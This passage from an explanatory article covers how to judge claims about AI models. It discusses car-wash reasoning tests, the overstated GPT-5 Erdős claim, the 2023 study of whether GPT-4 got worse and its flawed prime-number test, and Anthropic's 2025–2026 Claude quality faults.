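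Most other models made the same mistake as the four assistants. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that the software company Opper asked 53 models the question, and 42 answered "walk" on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten times, five were always right, 33 were always wrong and 15 gave mixed answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the five that were always right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and the newer GPT-5.2 was wrong every time.

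Opper also had a polling service put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven models did better. The people had to choose between two buttons and may not have thought for long, but the result contradicts the idea that any human would know the answer. Opper used the test to advertise its service for improving models' answers, so it had a reason to make the problem look important. But it published the full results, which makes them easier to check.

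A correct answer to the question doesn't prove much either. Perplexity's Sonar got it right the first time, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. It then got the question wrong ten times in a row.

A model could also say "drive" because it prefers driving, whatever the errand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this with 100 pairs of questions that differed by a small edit. In one version, an unstated requirement made the less convenient option correct, as when someone has to move a couch. In the other, the edit removed the requirement, for instance by changing the couch to a lamp. The researchers calculated how much a model's choices depended on the requirement:

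selectivity = share choosing the less convenient option when it is necessary − share choosing it when it isn't

A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the first kind right but has a selectivity of zero.

| | Less convenient option when necessary | Less convenient option when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 87 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
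| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

Only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored above the human raters, with 88 points. The human score is probably a little too high because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

Problems like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. Models answered these correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time. The tests used models available in July 2026, five months after the original post. They didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show whether the best models of late 2026 still make this mistake.

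Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 questions with an impossible premise, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided it 44.5% of the time, although it made no mistakes on Li and colleagues' questions when the requirement applied.

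The main reason for the difference is probably how Wu and colleagues chose their questions. They tried each one on a strong model, kept those it failed and rewrote those it passed to make the trap harder to spot. People on social networks make a similar selection when they keep the funny failures and ignore the rest. The researchers did it deliberately to find weaknesses, and they warn that their scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They also graded more strictly, counting an answer as a failure if the model pointed out the problem but still gave a plan, which Opus 4.6 did in 13% of its answers.

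The instructions a model receives can also change the result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 20 trials when it received only short instructions for reasoning step by step. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a real product, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and six of 20 with another. Two people could therefore honestly post opposite results from the same model. People may also be using different models. Karpathy complained that many viral failures came from old or free versions.

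### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how a modest claim about GPT-5 grew in October 2025. It concerned the unsolved problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. Mark Sellke, also a mathematician, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder.

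Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on Bloom's website means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil later deleted his post.

Someone who read only Weil's post would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's ability to do original mathematics. The mockery that followed could also have misled people who read nothing else, because GPT-5 had achieved something real by finding papers unknown to the person who maintains the list. None of the posts quoted in these reports gave a success rate, which would have required counting the problems for which GPT-5 searched and found nothing.

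Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far more famous than any of the ten Erdős problems. The Erdős episode could have made people slower to believe the announcement. To find out, researchers would have had to compare people who remembered Weil's claim with people who had never heard of it, because some critics, such as Gary Marcus, already doubted AI's progress in mathematics before Weil's post.

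Formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof, lets people accept such a result without trusting the company. It wouldn't have prevented the mistake in 2025, though. The solutions GPT-5 found were correct but had already been published, which a proof checker can't detect. This is much less of a concern for Navier–Stokes, because mathematicians would have noticed an earlier solution to one of the most famous problems in their field.

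### Did GPT-4 get worse?

By the summer of 2023, many enthusiastic users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. The researchers asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. A *Fortune* headline (Confino, 2023) reported GPT-4's fall as 98% to 2% and didn't mention GPT-3.5's improvement.

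All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the correct answer was always "yes". *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a follow-up test with 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always classified a number as prime, and the June version nearly always classified it as not prime. Even when the March version listed the possible factors, it usually didn't check whether any of them divided the number.

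If each version answered "prime" equally often whatever the number, the March version would get 97.6% of the primes and 2.4% of the other numbers right, an average of 50%. The June version would get 2.4% and 97.6% right, also averaging 50%. GPT-4's guesses had changed, but not its ability to recognise prime numbers. The car-wash question has the same weakness when researchers use it alone, because "drive" is always correct.

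In the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's programs that an automatic grader accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. In *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user cited a recheck of the 50 June programs without these marks. This time 35 passed instead of 5, compared with 26 for the March version, so GPT-4 had apparently become better at programming. Chen and colleagues included the same correction in a later version of their paper.

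The complaints had some basis, however. The researchers had asked for "the code only", and the June version didn't follow that instruction. It also became worse at following other simple formatting instructions. When they asked for a lower-case "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the later version capitalised the first letter. A person would hardly notice, but software that expected the exact text could stop working. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that users who rely on such software get little comfort from knowing the model still has the ability they need.

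Some users may also have seen a decline where there was none, because they noticed more of GPT-4's limits as they used it more. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a worse answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Chen and colleagues checked for this by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, which is more than random variation would explain.

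A model can change while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Faults that users noticed first

In August 2024, users complained that Claude had become less helpful. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that its initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it hadn't changed the model. A year later, similar complaints turned out to be right.

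From August to early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August, according to Anthropic, as quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Users began complaining in August, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation.

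Many people noticed the faults because even a fault that affects few requests can reach many users. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, says one fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its worst, while about 30% of Claude Code users encountered it at least once. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of encountering it. An evaluator who checked only the average score might see almost no change.

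Some users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse when demand was high. The company denied this in a passage quoted by Willison: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." If that is true, users correctly noticed that the answers had got worse, but some were mistaken about the cause.

It happened again in spring 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes:

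- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting too long for answers.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep most final answers under 100 words, and this made its programming worse.

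Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but couldn't reproduce the problems at first, either in its tests or in its own use of Claude. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had been using different versions of Claude Code from the public. The company then ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop caused by the word limit. Anthropic had reversed all three changes or fixed their effects by 20 April.

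Software that connected directly to the models was unaffected, so a researcher testing Claude that way could have found no decline while Claude Code users were getting worse results. Both would have been right, because the users were judging the product and not just the model.

Anthropic couldn't have known from complaints alone which of these cases it was dealing with, since users had also complained in 2024, when it found nothing wrong. The company says feedback sent through Claude Code and specific, reproducible examples posted online eventually helped it find the faults in 2026. Other people can test such examples, which they can't do with a post saying only that Claude has become stupid.
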